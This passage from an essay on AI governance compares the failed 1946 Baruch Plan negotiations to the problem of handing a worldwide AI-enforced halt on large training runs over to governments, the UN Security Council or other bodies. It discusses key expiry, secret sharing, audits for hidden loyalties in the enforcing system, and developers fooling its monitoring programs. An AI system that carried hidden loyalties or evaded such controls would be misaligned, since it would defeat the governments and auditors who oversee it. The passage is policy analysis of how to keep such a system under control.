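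President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he added swift punishment for violators that no veto could block. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after governments had agreed on an adequate control system and it was working effectively, and Baruch gave no date for this. He said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon. Truman wrote to him in July that they should not throw away their gun until they were sure the rest of the world couldn't arm.

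Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed Baruch's order by proposing that governments destroy their atomic weapons first and settle the control system afterwards. Under his proposed convention, governments would outlaw the weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six (*Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, National Library of New Zealand). Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The Soviet Union wanted any inspections to be periodic, with no inspectors living permanently in the country.

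Each side's plan contained what the other feared most. The Americans feared that once they had destroyed their bombs, the Soviet Union would refuse inspections or secretly build its own. Soviet officials feared opening their territory, giving up their uranium and losing their veto over punishments while the United States kept its bombs until a majority it could usually count on decided the system was safe. The United States could also stop halfway and keep what it had learned about Soviet industry. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the American plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

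The Soviet position moved a little. A scientific adviser warned Molotov that opposing all verification looked weak, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Security Council asked for a second report instead of adopting the plan. In March 1947 Gromyko was still demanding the destruction of all bombs before anyone signed a treaty, a newspaper reported at the time (Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*).

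That year the delegates also failed to agree on what "destruction" meant. The Americans wanted to take the bombs apart and use the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes under international control. They said the fuel was the real danger, and a Soviet amendment calling for destruction didn't cover it. Governments that agreed to "destroy" an enforcing system could similarly disagree about whether that included its chips, training data and sensor software.

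The plan might have failed even with a better sequence. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first one in August 1949. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Still, the dispute over sequence let both governments refuse without admitting that they preferred to have the bomb.

### A better order for the holder

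The holder is in a stronger position than the United States was during its atomic monopoly. American experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build a bomb, but they knew the monopoly would end, which gave the United States a reason to bargain early. After an AI-enforced halt, the enforcing system stops anyone from catching up. Other governments can't count on the holder's power fading, so they have more reason than Gromyko had to distrust a promise to give up power without a date.

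The holder also has less to fear from moving first than the United States did in 1946, when it had no inspectors in the Soviet Union. In the running case, the holder's sensors would still detect large training runs after it gave up its access to the electricity grids. The holder should therefore begin by destroying the wider power, which governments fear most and the halt doesn't need. Governments could then audit the system, and after that the trustees would install their own keys.

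Engineers could also build the system to enforce the holder's promise, which nobody could do with an atomic bomb. They could program each sensor and switch to reject the holder's signature after a set date, perhaps three years away, and publish the software so that any government could check it. The standing order to stop forbidden runs would remain, so the halt would continue even if the trustees were late. The holder would then have no reason to delay the audit, and governments would have no reason to rush it. Engineers would still have to look for hidden ways around the date, just as auditors have to look for hidden loyalties.

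The parties should also choose outside judges to certify each stage. In 1946 the majority wanted the Commission to decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin, but the Soviet Union expected to lose every such vote. Judges whom both the holder and the main governments had accepted in advance would be harder to dismiss.

### Which option fits which recipient

**National governments.** Dismantling is the best fit for a full return of power to all states. Giving nearly two hundred governments a copy of the system would give each a powerful AI that could break into its neighbours' grids. The holder should delete the model and leave the sensors reporting to all governments simultaneously. Simple programs in the switches could still stop a run above 10^24 operations, since counting operations doesn't require a general AI. Over time, developers would find ways to deceive these programs,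 perhaps with help from models that predate the halt, so the halt would increasingly depend on inspectors and on whether cheating was worthwhile. Any full return has this weakness. If governments took back everything except authority over dangerous AI, the holder could share the keys among trustees and let each government read the sensors on its own territory.

**The Security Council.** The Council could take control of the keys at once, but it lacks the engineers to run the system. The holder's staff could run it under contract until UN inspectors were ready, provided that the holder's own keys had expired. Engineers could roughly reproduce the Council's voting rule with secret sharing, by splitting the key into one part that needs all five permanent members and another that needs any four of the ten elected members. Under the Charter, a permanent member can let a decision pass by abstaining,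 but here withholding its piece would block the decision. This makes the halt harder to lift, which is tolerable, but the same lock should not apply to lowering the limit.

**A new multinational body.** A council of the United States and China would need to share control of the enforcing system from the first day, because neither would trust a system that the other could command alone. If an American company held the system, China would also have good reason to suspect a hidden loyalty, and Chinese auditors would need the same access to the weights as American ones. If control were split into only two pieces, losing one would lock out both countries, so neutral countries should store spares. A body with more members could transfer the daily work to its technical staff and have its members share only the power to change the standing orders.

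**A global constituent assembly** should never control the system, so the holder would transfer it to the interim custodian, with shared keys that can't raise the limit. The custodian shouldn't dismantle the system before the assembly decides, because it can delete the system later but might be unable to rebuild it. As with the smallpox stocks, that decision could be put off for decades, so the interim agreement should set a date for the vote on whether to keep the system and say what happens if nobody votes.
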